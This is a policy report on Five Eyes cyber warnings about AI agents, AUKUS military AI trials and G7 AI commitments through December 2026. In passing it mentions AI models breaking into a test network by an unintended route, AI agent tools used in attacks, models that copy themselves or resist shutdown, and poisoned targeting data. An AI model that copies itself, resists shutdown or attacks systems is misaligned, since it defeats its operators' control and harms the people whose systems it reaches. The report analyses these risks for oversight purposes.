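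Two of the agencies later qualified the advice. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended safeguards such as live monitoring and a way to halt the agent. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) says that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers. One likely reason is that attackers lose little if their agent crashes the victim's machines, while defenders need those machines to keep running.

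### What ministers promised in August 2026

The Five Country Ministerial met two months after the warning. Its communiqué, *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (Australian Department of Home Affairs, 2026), has three short paragraphs on AI and national security, and their verbs vary widely in strength.

In their firmest promise, the ministers "committed to deepen collaboration with industry", including by "enabling timely access to frontier models" for secure innovation and cyber security. This is a political commitment that an ally could remind Washington of. But the ministers did not say who would get access, who would provide it or what counts as timely.

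The promise could mean that AI companies will let government cyber agencies try new models early, or that the United States will let its allies use American models, an issue that had become pressing since June. The first reading fits the text better because the sentence is about working with industry. Under either reading, an ally could complain about waiting two months for a model, and the American government could reply that two months was timely.

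The ministers were much more cautious about which models governments should examine. They said only that they had "discussed" the characteristics of a model that "may require additional government scrutiny". One such characteristic might be the ability to break into a network without human help. The ministers published no list of characteristics and did not promise to agree on one, although some commentary calls this passage a commitment.

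The ministers also shared lessons from national tabletop exercises on AI, but did not publish those lessons. In a tabletop exercise, officials talk through an imagined crisis, deciding at each stage whom they would call and what they would do. This is an easy way to discover, for example, that nobody has the legal power to disconnect a faulty system. The communiqué refers to each country's own exercises, so it doesn't show that the five have rehearsed a crisis together.

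Under their other priorities, the ministers also say that terrorists can use AI for propaganda, fundraising and planning attacks, and that AI is a large part of why online scams are growing so fast. On terrorism, they agreed to jointly assess emerging threats, which is more concrete than most of what they said about AI itself. The AI passage presents the danger mainly as malicious people using AI. It does not mention systems that act against their operators' wishes, although the cyber agencies had written about this in May.

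### The evidence by December 2026

In early November, the main sign of change was the number of software flaws that companies were repairing. Richard Horne, head of the British NCSC and one of the six who signed the June warning, said major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. Horne expected an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents in the coming months, but experts had not yet seen attackers exploit more flaws, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). The repairs could so far have been good news, since attackers can no longer use a repaired flaw against people who install the update.

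Three weeks later, on 24 November, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were using agent software designed for red teaming, in which an organisation has experts attack its own systems to find weaknesses. The most prominent tool was Artex, which someone reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October. These tools work quickly, search exhaustively and cost little to run (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). They are also noisy, which makes them easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that later versions might be stealthier.

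The June warning was right about the timing, since the rise began within about three months, but less accurate about the kind of change. The NCSC found that attackers were exploiting no new types of weakness and that the tools gave them no capability a typical attacker lacked. Many were using cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones, while the June statement had concentrated on frontier models. Denying foreigners access to the best models would not have stopped someone running Artex on an open model.

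The evidence is still thin. It covers a few months in one country and includes no figure for the "marked rise". It also relies partly on organisations reporting attacks, which they may do more readily when AI is in the news. The rise began in September, so it is odd that experts could not yet see it in early November, though the NCSC may have needed time to recognise a pattern in separate incidents.

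A test result published on 1 December came closer to the transformation that the agency heads had predicted. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute. The designers had planted no flaw in the test's practice network, so the models had to find an unintended way in.

The NCSC said in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in frontier models changes the risk calculation for every organisation. The test shows what these models can do in a practice network, and attackers may not yet have models as good. But the NCSC expects the danger to grow, and in *Cyber chief* (2026) it predicted AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

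### Is this just ordinary cyber hygiene?

Critics have said since 2023 that the joint advice on AI contains little beyond cyber hygiene, which is routine upkeep such as installing updates and removing old accounts. SiliconANGLE's *Cross-government cybersecurity best practices announced for safer AI development* (2023) described the first guidelines as a curious collection of common-sense suggestions. Cybersecurity Dive wrote that the recommendations of June 2026 mirror what experts have been saying for decades.

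The agencies largely agree that established security practice still applies. The six officials wrote that their five actions "are not new, but are now urgent". The NCSC argues that AI has made neglect more dangerous. A forgotten password key might once have gone unnoticed for years, but an AI agent can find it in minutes. According to Martin, good ordinary practice could have prevented nearly everything the NCSC has seen. The guidance on agents likewise treats AI systems as IT systems, which organisations should protect within their existing security programmes.

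This is a good answer for the attacks seen so far. It is less convincing for flaws that only the attacker knows about, because no fix exists yet. The officials expected AI to reveal more of these flaws. Some of their other advice would still help, since an attacker can't reach a system that is offline and can do less damage in a network divided into separate parts. In December, the NCSC repeated the old advice to expose less to the internet and install fixes, but cut the deadline for installing them to hours.

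Many organisations will struggle to meet it. A hospital scanner may run only on software that its maker stopped updating years ago, and a water company may have to shut down a plant to install a fix. Decades of the same advice have not solved these problems, partly because solving them is expensive. The NCSC blamed "tech on the cheap" in November and called for urgent investment, but the agency heads offered no public money in their June statement, even for hospitals and water companies.

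## What has AUKUS built with military AI, and does it make that AI safer?

Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States have used AUKUS to develop AI that looks for military targets and submarines, and their forces have steered each other's uncrewed vehicles from the other side of the world. Almost all of this has happened in trials, and the first joint equipment is due in 2027. The three governments have published very little about how often the AI makes mistakes.

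### Who runs the AI work

AI and autonomy together are one of Pillar II's six technology areas. The others, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS Advanced Capabilities*, are quantum technology, cyber, electronic warfare, undersea warfare, and hypersonic weapons and defences against them. An AI and Autonomy Working Group includes officials and scientists from the three countries. AUKUS has no armed forces of its own, so anything the group develops reaches troops only if a national defence ministry decides to buy it.

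The group's main programme is Resilient and Autonomous AI Technologies (RAAIT). A resilient system keeps working when an enemy jams its signals or conditions differ from what its designers expected. The navies test uncrewed vessels and the software that controls them in their own series of trials, Maritime Big Play.

### Trials on land and in the air

The AI trials began in April 2023 at Upavon in southern England. According to the British Ministry of Defence, drones and ground vehicles from the three countries searched for military targets together. The countries swapped AI models and retrained some while the drones were flying, which could let a drone learn to recognise a new target without landing.

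In early 2024 the partners rehearsed a whole attack, from search to simulated strike, at Project Convergence, a multinational exercise that the US Army hosted. GPS World's *AUKUS conducts trials for autonomous, AI-enabled sensing systems* describes one sequence. A British RedKite drone searched for opposing forces and adjusted its search as it gathered data. A second drone took detailed pictures to confirm what RedKite had found. A plug-in for a military map application sent the results to an operations centre, where a human "AI officer" checked them and then authorised an Australian XT-8 drone to carry out a simulated strike.

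The exercise showed that equipment from different countries could work as a single chain with a person in it. It's harder to tell how effective the person's check was. The partners wanted to minimise the time between spotting an enemy and responding, and checking adds to that time. An officer with ten seconds and a blurred picture would probably approve whatever the software suggested. Neither GPS World nor the Australian Department of Defence (2024), which also described the exercise, reported how long the officer had, how often the AI was wrong or whether the officer ever refused a strike.

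The next big test was Talisman Sabre, an exercise in Australia in July 2025. An opposing force tried to land from the sea at Shoalwater Bay in Queensland, and the partners used autonomous systems in the air, on land and at sea to detect and delay it. The Australian Department of Defence said staff from the three countries carried out surveillance and simulated strikes, directed by a military headquarters. This was closer to a real operation than a few drones flying together, since the systems faced an opponent. But the department published no results showing how well the AI did, such as the share of landing craft it found.

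In March 2026 the partners flew drones at a British Army experiment on Salisbury Plain. The experiment was mainly about data, and a shared command hub let the three forces exchange sensor readings and mission information almost immediately.

### How one country's data can train another's drone

Before RAAIT, each country trained its own models on its own data and ran them on its own equipment. Kimberly Sablon, then the Pentagon official responsible for trusted AI and autonomy, told GPS World that the three countries could now use any combination of datasets, models and platforms. Suppose Australia has pictures of vehicles in dry scrubland, and Britain wants its drones to recognise those vehicles. The work might go like this:

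1. Australian analysts go through thousands of drone pictures, draw a box around each vehicle and label it, for example as a tank or a civilian truck.
2. The three countries agree on what the labels mean. If Australians label an armoured ambulance "armoured vehicle" and Americans label it "ambulance", the model will learn a muddle.
3. An American team trains a model on the Australian pictures together with its own. The model guesses what is in each picture, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make wrong guesses less likely.
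4. British engineers convert the model so that it runs on their drone's small computer. They test it on pictures from the drone's own camera, which may be less sharp than the Australian one.
5. The drone reports what it finds in a format that all three countries' map software can read. Analysts label its new pictures and add them to the training data.

The main benefit is more varied training data. A model trained only on pictures of vehicles in a desert may miss them in a wet English field, and no single country trains its forces everywhere. Sablon said the coalition was stronger because its systems no longer learned only from American operational data. A country can also share a finished model without sharing the original pictures, which avoids some of the problems the Five Eyes agencies face with classified data. However, experts can sometimes recover traces of the training data from a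 model.

But shared models spread mistakes as easily as skills. If the Australian analysts mislabel the ambulance, British and American drones may mislabel it too. An enemy camouflage pattern that fools one country's drones may also fool the other two countries' drones. Separate national models would tend to make different mistakes.

### Finding submarines from the air

An aircraft hunting a submarine drops sonobuoys, which float on the surface, listen underwater and send the sounds back by radio. Operators on board try to pick out a submarine from the noise of ships, waves and whales. During Talisman Sabre 2025, the AUKUS partners ran jointly developed AI algorithms on an Australian P-8A patrol aircraft for the first time. The algorithms analyse data from all three countries' sonobuoys, and the Australian Department of Defence says they help forces locate and identify submarines faster than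 human operators could alone.

Speed is useful because a submarine can move out of range while the crew is still listening. But a fast algorithm isn't necessarily accurate, and because submarines are rare, even a small error rate can produce far more false alarms than real detections. Suppose an algorithm examines 10,000 sounds, only one of which comes from a submarine, and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The crew would get about 100 false alarms and at most one real detection. Checking every alarm could take up much of the time the algorithm saved, but acting without checking could lead the crew to chase a whale or attack the wrong vessel.

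The department gives no error rates. There is good reason to keep them secret, because an adversary who knew which submarines the algorithms miss would know how to hide. But as a result, outsiders know only that the system ran on one aircraft during an exercise and that officials were pleased with it.

### The undersea-vehicle project

On 30 May 2026, the three defence ministers announced a signature project on payloads for uncrewed undersea vehicles, meaning the sensors, weapons and other equipment they carry. The payloads should fit the vehicles of all three countries, according to the Australian Department of Defence (2026). An Australian vehicle might then carry a British sensor, much as a British drone might run an American AI model.

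In the Australian Defence Ministers' *Opening remarks AUKUS Defence Ministers' Meeting, Singapore* (2026), John Healey, then the British defence secretary, promised more than £150 million, and Australia's Richard Marles said the equipment would reach forces the following year. Australia has also budgeted up to A$5.8 billion over a decade for uncrewed undersea warfare, including A$1.7 billion for a fleet of Ghost Shark vehicles. This is national spending that would probably have gone ahead without the joint project.

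The announcement was mostly about hardware, but the vehicles depend on autonomy more than most drones do. Radio waves barely travel through seawater, and sound travels further but carries little information. An operator therefore can't steer a deeply submerged vehicle the way a pilot steers an aerial drone, so the vehicle has to make many decisions itself.

The partners have practised together at sea since 2024. The Australian Department of Defence and the Royal Navy's *AUKUS nations to build on last year’s successes* (2026) describe most of the trials before October 2026.

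| Date | Place | What the partners did |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Jervis Bay, Australia, and the US coast | Operators in each country remotely controlled uncrewed systems off the other's coast |
| July 2025 | Talisman Sabre, Australia | Staff in Australia operated an extra-large undersea vehicle in the UK; the partners and Japan used underwater sound to give a large vehicle its tasks |
| Late 2025 | Australia's east coast | More than 200 people tested around 30 new systems, and companies adapted them during the exercise |
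| July 2026 | Rim of the Pacific exercise, Hawaii | Undersea vehicles took part in scenarios about protecting seabed infrastructure |
| October 2026 | Off San Diego, California | Companies and forces demonstrated payloads and control software, among other systems |

The October trials were the first Maritime Big Play after the ministers' announcement. Just before they began, the Australian Defence Ministers' *Australia advances undersea warfare capabilities* (2026) reported that Australia was fitting payloads to the underwater vehicles Ghost Shark and Speartooth and to the uncrewed vessel Bluebottle. The payloads could release sea mines, supplies or small aircraft, but only some of the payloads were due to be used in the exercise.

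Two British companies brought software, according to Newsroom America's *UK Defence Firms Showcase Underwater Tech at AUKUS Maritime Big Play* (2026), which is based on a government release. SEA showed a tool that predicts how well underwater communications will work in given conditions. DAS showed a program that lets underwater vehicles divide tasks among themselves with less direction from a command centre. For example, if one vehicle fails while out of contact, another might take over its search area. A company representative said this made the vehicles more responsive and reliable when communications are poor, but the release contains no measurements.

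In an AUKUS test in British waters in September, Britain and the United States fired a heavyweight torpedo from Excalibur, a 12-metre British undersea drone. The torpedo was a US-Australian design. Neither country had launched a heavyweight torpedo from an uncrewed undersea vessel before, according to *Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

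The same announcement, on 22 September, introduced a partnership on AI and autonomy between Britain and the United States, without Australia. The British Ministry of Defence's Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce and the US Department of War's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office are to work together on AI for detecting threats and protecting infrastructure, including sea lanes and airspace. Prime Minister Andy Burnham called it a "new defence partnership", but elsewhere the announcement refers only to "the launch of work" on one. The announcement gives no budget, deadline or list of projects. Two countries can usually agree faster than three, but Australia may have to wait for the best work if it moves to the new partnership.

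### What the export exemption changed

Military cooperation also depends on whether companies may share their technology. The US International Traffic in Arms Regulations control military equipment, technical data and services. Before September 2024, a US company generally needed a licence or other approval from the State Department to send them to Australia or Britain. An American engineer could need approval to explain to a British colleague how a drone's targeting software works.

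The US Department of State (2024) created an export licence exemption for Australia and Britain in August 2024. Both allies made matching changes, and from 1 September companies could move most controlled goods, technology and services among the three countries without a licence, according to the Australian Defence Ministers' *Generational export reforms to boost AUKUS trade and collaboration* (2024).

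The US Department of State's final rule, *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025), sets several conditions on the exemption. Australian and British companies must join a list of authorised users, and American ones must register with the State Department. Transfers must normally stay within the three countries. Companies may send classified items if they meet the other requirements. An Australian company that receives American drone software must get US government permission before selling it to Japan. The same restriction applies to equipment that the company builds using American technical data.

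Canada is outside the scheme. A commenter asked the State Department to extend the exemption to Canada, but the department replied that Congress had created it only for Australia and Britain. Canada has an older exemption and, like Australia and Britain, can get faster decisions on exports that still need a licence. For some purposes, the Five Eyes countries therefore share secrets more freely than the equipment that uses them.

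The biggest exception is the Excluded Technology List, which includes some missile and stealth technology. Items on the list need a licence even if both companies have approval. The State Department estimated that the list would exclude about 18% of licence requests for Australia and Britain, according to PolicyRisk's *US, UK, Australia Simplify Defense Item Trade Exemptions*. But the most advanced technology is the most likely to be on the list, and Pillar II exists to share advanced technology. The final rule left the list unchanged and promised yearly reviews for the first five years, as Hogan Lovells' *US Department of State issues Final Rule implementing AUKUS exemptions* notes. In May 2026 the three ministers backed steps to shorten the list, according to the Australian Submarine Agency's *AUKUS Defence Ministers’ meeting held in Singapore* (2026), but did not name any technology to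 remove.

The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS Licence free Environment* (2024) estimated that about 900 permits a year would no longer be needed for Australian exports worth A$5 billion, and about 200 for British exports to Australia worth A$129 million. It also estimated that the American exemption would cover 70% of the US defence exports to Australia that fall under the arms regulations.

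Early use was much smaller. In less than six months, more than 210 Australian companies gained access and exported just over A$25 million without licences, according to *Australian businesses benefitting from AUKUS reforms*, a government release reprinted by Asia Pacific Defence Reporter. At A$5 billion a year, trade over that period would be about A$2 billion, so only around 1% had moved to the new system. A slow start is normal, since companies had to register and may have been using licences they already held. By December 2025, more than 700 Australian and British organisations had become authorised users.

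Even so, companies seem to have gone on applying for licences they didn't need. In February 2026 senior American and Australian officials exchanged letters encouraging companies to use the exemptions instead, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Utilising the AUKUS licence-free environment to support projects under AUKUS [and GWEO]* (2026). The letters did not change the law. A cautious lawyer could easily prefer to apply for a licence, because the company then gets an official answer. If it relies on the exemption, it has to judge for itself whether it qualifies and may face penalties if it is wrong.

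For AI, the exemption makes it easier to exchange military software, technical data and expert help. It does not guarantee access to commercial frontier models, and in June 2026 the United States barred allies' citizens from two Anthropic models.

### Has Pillar II delivered enough?

Healey admitted in Singapore that "for too long with AUKUS, we talked too much and delivered too little", but said this had changed. Outside experts had been making that criticism for some time. In August 2025 Abraham Denmark, who helped establish AUKUS, and Charles Edel, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, called its technology priorities "too broad and unfocused", according to The Strategist's *If AUKUS Pillar Two isn’t focused*. The United States Studies Centre's *AUKUS Pillar II is failing in its mission* argued that the partners should have started with military needs rather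 than exciting technologies.

In *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver*, a policy brief published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute on 3 December 2026, Bryce Barros argues that a successful experiment does not by itself equip forces. Someone must use the result to decide whether to develop the system further, buy it and issue it. The brief therefore recommends that the partners start with a shared problem, check whether existing equipment or different tactics could solve it, and run experiments only on what remains. Barros would judge Pillar II by how well its systems meet agreed requirements and how long they take to reach forces, not by the number of demonstrations.

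By that standard, the P-8A algorithms look promising but unproven. They address a clear problem, and the partners have run them on an aircraft that Australia already flies. The public record covers their first use in an exercise but doesn't show whether crews now rely on them during ordinary patrols. The October trials are even harder to judge, because the official accounts mostly describe what companies showed and hardly mention what anyone decided to buy.

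The undersea project meets some of Barros's demands, since it has money and a delivery date, but its purpose is less clear. The ministers want the payloads to protect seabed infrastructure, spy, strike, carry supplies, hunt submarines, attack ships, deal with mines, jam electronics and support operations near contested coasts, which is close to everything an undersea vehicle could do. The partners have published no performance requirements, and with so many goals they could call the project a success if they delivered one useful sensor in 2027.

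Some of the criticism may be too harsh. A government may have good reason not to announce a working weapon, and the export changes took years of legal work that had no visible result. *AUKUS Turns Five* (Edel, September 2026) takes a middle position, describing AUKUS as a framework for deterrence that now has to be shown to work.

The United States Studies Centre's *Impact and effort* (2026), published before the undersea announcement, suggests three projects that could produce results sooner because they build on existing work. They are also a useful test of how speed and safety fit together, though the centre does not rank them on that basis.

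The first is a joint version of Replicator, a US initiative to field thousands of cheap, expendable uncrewed systems. The centre sees this as a way to offset China's larger numbers and to build more drones outside the United States. The AI officer at Project Convergence had only one strike to consider, but one person couldn't check every target for a swarm of hundreds of drones. The partners would need more officers, stricter limits on what the drones may attack, or greater trust in the software.

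The centre also wants the partners to work with the US Joint Fires Network, which uses AI to combine battlefield data and speed up decisions, including targeting. It cites predictions by US defence officials that commanders will soon have seconds instead of minutes to decide. Shorter decision times would make shared data more valuable but leave less time to catch a false detection.

The third proposal is a competition for companies to improve logistics in places where an enemy can attack supplies. Militaries have long used AI for logistics. In 1991, US planners used a program called DART to compare ways of moving forces to the Gulf, and it helped tanks and heavy artillery arrive three weeks early. Logistics gets less attention than swarms, but it is probably the best place for the partners to start, because a person usually has time to notice a planning error and the software doesn't choose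 whom to attack. People could still die if an error delays ammunition or medicine.

### What AUKUS does about AI risk

AUKUS probably makes military AI a little more reliable, mostly as a by-product of making it work across three countries. More varied data should reduce some errors, and engineers who run someone else's model on their own drone are likely to find faults the model's designers missed. The public evidence does not show whether these gains outweigh the risks of faster decisions and shared mistakes.

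Shared testing is the most promising part. In February 2026 the Royal Navy listed an AUKUS "test and reference environment" among its plans for the year, along with common control software and a common baseline for autonomous systems. The environment would let the three countries simulate real operations, so they could run the same model through the same storm and compare the results. Otherwise, Britain might test a model in calm water and Australia might test it in rough seas, and neither would know whether the other's result applied to its own vehicles. The Business Council of Australia's *Australia's AUKUS Pillar II opportunity* also proposes an AI test site under Pillar II. But the governments have published neither the tests nor any results, and it is unclear whether a model that fails in one country would be barred from use in the other two.

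The partners have paid more visible attention to reliability under attack. In late 2023 they exposed robotic ground vehicles to electronic attacks in Australia, in a trial called Trusted Operation of Robotic Vehicles in Contested Environments. The DAS software is likewise meant to keep underwater vehicles working when communications fail. Public accounts of the trials cover jamming and lost signals much more than attempts to deceive the AI. An enemy might corrupt the AI's training data, or paint a vehicle so that the AI mistakes it for something else. The AI would then keep running with full communications but give wrong answers.

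AUKUS is least clear about human authority over the use of force. The Australian Department of Defence has promised, in general terms, that the partners support safe and responsible military AI and that their work will remain consistent with each country's international legal obligations. AUKUS appears to have no public rule on which decisions a person must make, how much time and information that person needs, or whether one country's officer may approve a strike by another country's drone.

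Project Convergence shows why such a rule would help. A British drone found the target, a person approved the strike and an Australian drone carried it out. If the target had been a real ambulance, investigators would have had to work out whether the training data, the model, the drone's camera or the person who approved the strike was at fault, and the evidence might have been spread across three countries with different secrecy rules. The partners could agree in advance to keep common records and share them after an accident. They may already have agreed to this in secret, but other allies who want to join their operations cannot check.

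Underwater, even the AI officer may be out of contact. An armed vehicle that loses contact can either hold fire until someone reaches it or follow instructions it received before it left. Holding fire keeps a person in charge, but an enemy could then stop the vehicle from firing by blocking its communications. Advance instructions require commanders to decide hours or days earlier what it may attack, and a fishing boat could enter the area in the meantime. The British announcement of the Excalibur firing does not explain how operators authorised the launch, or what the drone would have done if it had lost contact with them.

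## What has the G7 agreed on AI, and what followed?

The G7's main agreement on AI is a voluntary code of conduct for developers, published in 2023. Since then, G7 leaders have talked more about getting businesses to use AI. In June 2026 they asked finance ministers and cyber experts to keep working on the risks of frontier models. By December this had led to more meetings, a plan for crisis exercises and the possibility of a new group of senior officials.

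### How the G7 makes a commitment

The country that holds the presidency sets the year's priorities. The leaders' personal representatives, known as sherpas, negotiate the texts, while ministers work in parallel "tracks" on subjects such as finance, foreign affairs and digital policy. In his press conference closing the Évian summit in June 2026, President Emmanuel Macron (2026) thanked a "G7 Secretariat" for coordinating this work. He meant a French team that served France's presidency, not a permanent office.

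Every G7 member has to accept the wording of an agreement, so any one of them can weaken it. When digital ministers met in Paris in May 2026, AI's energy use was a key point of disagreement with the United States, according to Dawn's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact*. Agence Europe's *G7 agrees to protect minors online* also attributes the modest wording on data centres to American reservations.

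If the members can't agree, the host can publish a summary in its own name. Canada did this in 2025, after President Trump left the summit early (Bertuzzi, Liboreiro and Vakulina, *Six takeaways from the G7 summit in Évian*, 2026). Such a summary is useful evidence of what the members discussed, but other governments can say they never agreed to it.

No one enforces a G7 text after the summit, so the choice of verb matters a great deal. If leaders promise to fund a testing centre, anyone can later check whether it exists, but a single meeting is enough to fulfil a promise to discuss testing.

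### The Hiroshima principles and code

At their summit in Hiroshima in May 2023, G7 leaders accepted that their countries might regulate AI differently but wanted technical standards to reflect "shared democratic values", according to Global Government Forum's *G7 leaders ‘take stock’ of AI amid calls for shared governance standards*. They started the Hiroshima Process to work out what they could agree on. On 30 October 2023 they published a set of guiding principles and a longer code of conduct, both voluntary, for organisations that develop advanced AI.

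The two texts overlap almost completely. Each of the eleven principles reappears in the code as an action, with more detail on how to carry it out. That December the G7 added a version of the principles for everyone involved with AI, including users, with a twelfth principle on using AI responsibly. The code asks developers to:

1. identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, both before and after release
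2. look for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release
3. publish what their systems can do, where they fall short and what people should not use them for
4. share information about risks and incidents with other developers, governments and researchers
5. adopt and disclose policies for managing risk
6. invest in physical security, cyber security and protection against insiders
7. help people recognise AI-generated content, for example through watermarks, where this is technically feasible
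8. give priority to research on reducing risks
9. give priority to AI that helps with major problems such as climate change, health and education
10. help to develop and adopt international technical standards
11. take care over the data they put into models, and protect personal data and intellectual property

Under the code, developers should combine their own tests with independent outside ones, and test at several stages, especially before release. The code lists dangers to look for, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, and models that copy themselves or train other models. The G7 had therefore already asked companies in 2023 to check for behaviour that could lead to a loss of control. The code also says developers should not release systems in ways that pose substantial risks to safety, but it sets no measurable limit,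 so each company decides what "substantial" means.

The code's advice on model security is more practical. Developers should keep weights in a secure environment that few people can enter, and run a programme to detect insider threats. Doing this well would make a company a harder target for the thieves in the stolen-weights case, although the code doesn't specify how strong the protection should be.

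Incident sharing is the vaguest of the three. Developers should "work towards" reporting incidents and share information on such things as test reports, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. The code does not define an incident, set a deadline or name an office to receive reports. A developer that found its model had tried to copy itself to an outside server could wait six months, tell one friendly government in private, and reasonably claim to have followed the code.

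Nobody inspects companies to see whether they comply. The nearest thing to a check is the OECD's reporting framework, in which developers answer questions about their own practices.

### From safety to adoption, 2025

By the time Canada hosted the G7 leaders at Kananaskis in June 2025, their priority for AI was adoption, especially by small and medium-sized businesses, according to Goheen and van Nieuwstadt (2026) in *G7 France*, a collection published for the Évian summit. The leaders promised to help companies "move from AI experimentation to impact", as quoted by the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto. They also promised to use AI in energy systems and to keep funding programmes that help small firms adopt it.

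The leaders were still interested in AI itself. Scott, in *G7 France*, counts 70 technology commitments at Kananaskis, just over 67% of them on AI, compared with 33 the year before, over 85% of them on AI. The number of AI commitments therefore rose from about 28 to about 47. Ministers continued in the same direction in Montréal that December, opening the G7's *Industry, Digital and Technology Ministerial Declaration* (2025) with economic competitiveness and prosperity.

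Tech Policy Press' *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* criticised this change, arguing that governments were abandoning joint safety frameworks for national plans to promote AI and missing chances to work together on making the technology safe.

The criticism is fair of the leaders, but the Hiroshima Process continued. Canada kept working on the reporting framework during its presidency, and the OECD kept running it. Safety had become a job for ministers and officials, who can do careful technical work but can't easily persuade a reluctant president to accept a new obligation.

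### What the digital ministers said in May 2026

The G7's digital ministers met in Paris on 29 May 2026 and made secure AI the first of their four priorities. In their *Ministerial Declaration on Digital & Technology* (2026), they recognised that AI can have design flaws and security weaknesses, and that people may misuse it for cyberattacks or to develop chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. They wanted a "pro-innovation approach" to these risks.

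The ministers acknowledged the Hiroshima Process and commended a new version of the reporting framework. Their main promise about risk was to "initiate discussions" among governments, the OECD, an international network of AI institutes and others, so that different methods of assessing risk would be easier to understand and compare. This is worth doing, because if a French and a Japanese tester both rate a model "high risk" but mean different things by it, neither can use the other's result. However, the ministers did not promise a common method or ask anything new of developers.

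The wording had also changed since 2023. The Hiroshima texts aimed at "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, while the ministers' May declaration referred to "secure, responsible and trustworthy" AI. The change of one adjective may not mean much, but the declaration described AI risk only in terms of bugs and malicious people, and did not mention loss of control or models that copy themselves.

Two weeks earlier, a different group, the G7's Cybersecurity Working Group of national cyber security agencies, had produced something more concrete. It published a list, negotiated by Germany and Italy, of the minimum information that should accompany an AI system, according to a G7 (2026) statement on the group's work. This information works like the ingredients list on a food label. If researchers find a flaw in a widely used component, a hospital that has this information can check in minutes whether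 its own system contains that component.

### What the leaders agreed at Évian

G7 leaders met at Évian from 15 to 17 June and adopted nine joint statements, none of them mainly about AI. They dealt with frontier models in one paragraph of the statement on economic growth. They asked finance ministers and central bank governors "to further discuss emerging opportunities and potential risks" from AI, including in the financial sector. They wanted the G7 cyber expert group to share more information "as appropriate" and to identify the best security practices. They also encouraged "further dialogue" between cyber security agencies and existing G7 groups.

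These are requests to experts who were already discussing the subject, as the word "further" indicates, and "as appropriate" lets them decide how much to share. If an AI agent broke into a bank in Milan, Italy could withhold the details without breaking any promise made at Évian.

The cyber expert group is also narrower than its name suggests, because it belongs to the finance track and its members come from finance ministries, central banks and other financial authorities. It is well placed to discuss an attack on payment systems but seems poorly suited to receiving a warning about a biological weapon or a model that resists shutdown.

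Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) point out in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the leaders' texts did not mention the Hiroshima Process, although ministers had praised it less than three weeks before. The code and the reporting framework remain in place, but officials and companies can infer from the omission that the process was not among the leaders' priorities.

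In their call on protecting minors online, the G7 leaders at Évian discussed AI's effect on minors' safety and said that research "benefits from" shared data, impartial evaluations and common standards for assessing AI models. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, overstates this as a unanimous agreement to share data and to have such evaluations and standards. The leaders asked ministers to assess progress on child protection by the end of 2026, but set no deadline for the work on frontier models.

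### Lunch with the AI companies

On the last day, the leaders had a working lunch with the heads of AI companies. It was only the second formal summit session between G7 leaders and private companies, after a 2011 meeting with internet executives at Deauville, according to *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (Kirton, 2026). The timing was awkward because the United States had barred foreigners from two Anthropic models five days earlier.

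The guest list included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, as well as the heads of smaller firms such as Canada's Cohere, France's Mistral and Japan's Sakana AI, as Chan (2026) reported in *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*. Bitter sees this mix as a sign that the other G7 members did not want to depend on American companies.

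The three large American developers asked for a coalition led by the United States to set rules and standards. According to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026), which relayed a CNBC report based on an unnamed source, Amodei wanted countries to exclude China and cooperate on access to frontier models, trade in chips, and the risks of cyberattacks and bioterrorism. Companies have commercial reasons to want this, since one set of rules is cheaper to follow than several and an American-led body would probably suit American firms. Common standards would also make it easier for allies to compare test results.

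Macron told reporters that the leaders had agreed to build a "platform for discussion and cooperation" among democracies. It would set common standards and share information on security, and ministers would finalise the work in September. No leaders' statement includes this agreement or the "trusted partners" scheme that iTnews reported.

### What followed by December 2026

The digital ministers met online on 20 October, a month later than Macron had planned. France issued a chair's statement on the security of frontier models, which Kanehiro Akinai (2026) summarised in a Japanese news report based on the Japanese government's translation. The statement went further than the May declaration in describing the danger. It covered unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control, as well as cyber security problems and misuse. It also called for a coordinated approach to sharing information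 about risks and incidents.

The chair's statement was weaker on action. The ministers "were able to consider" ways of improving coordination, including a dedicated high-level group, but they did not decide to create it. Such a group could be useful because responsibility is currently split. Akinai lists four existing channels that deal with parts of the problem: a digital and technology working group, the cyber agencies' group, the finance track's cyber expert group and a diplomatic group on cyber issues. If a frontier model started attacking banks and power stations at once, all four might have a claim to handle it, and officials could lose hours finding out who was in charge. The United States takes over the G7 presidency in 2027, so it will have a large say in whether the group is created.

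Finance ministers and central bank governors had met in Bangkok five days earlier. They discussed how frontier models affect cyber risk in the financial sector and how to prepare for it together, according to the French presidency's communiqué, quoted in Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *G7*. This was what the leaders had asked them to do. The next day Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said the G7 intended to hold tabletop exercises on AI risks, though officials had given no date, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026). Sellers (2026), in *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm*, wrote that the ministers had approved the drills. The quoted passage of the communiqué mentions only discussion, so Katayama's statement is the better guide to how firm the plan was.

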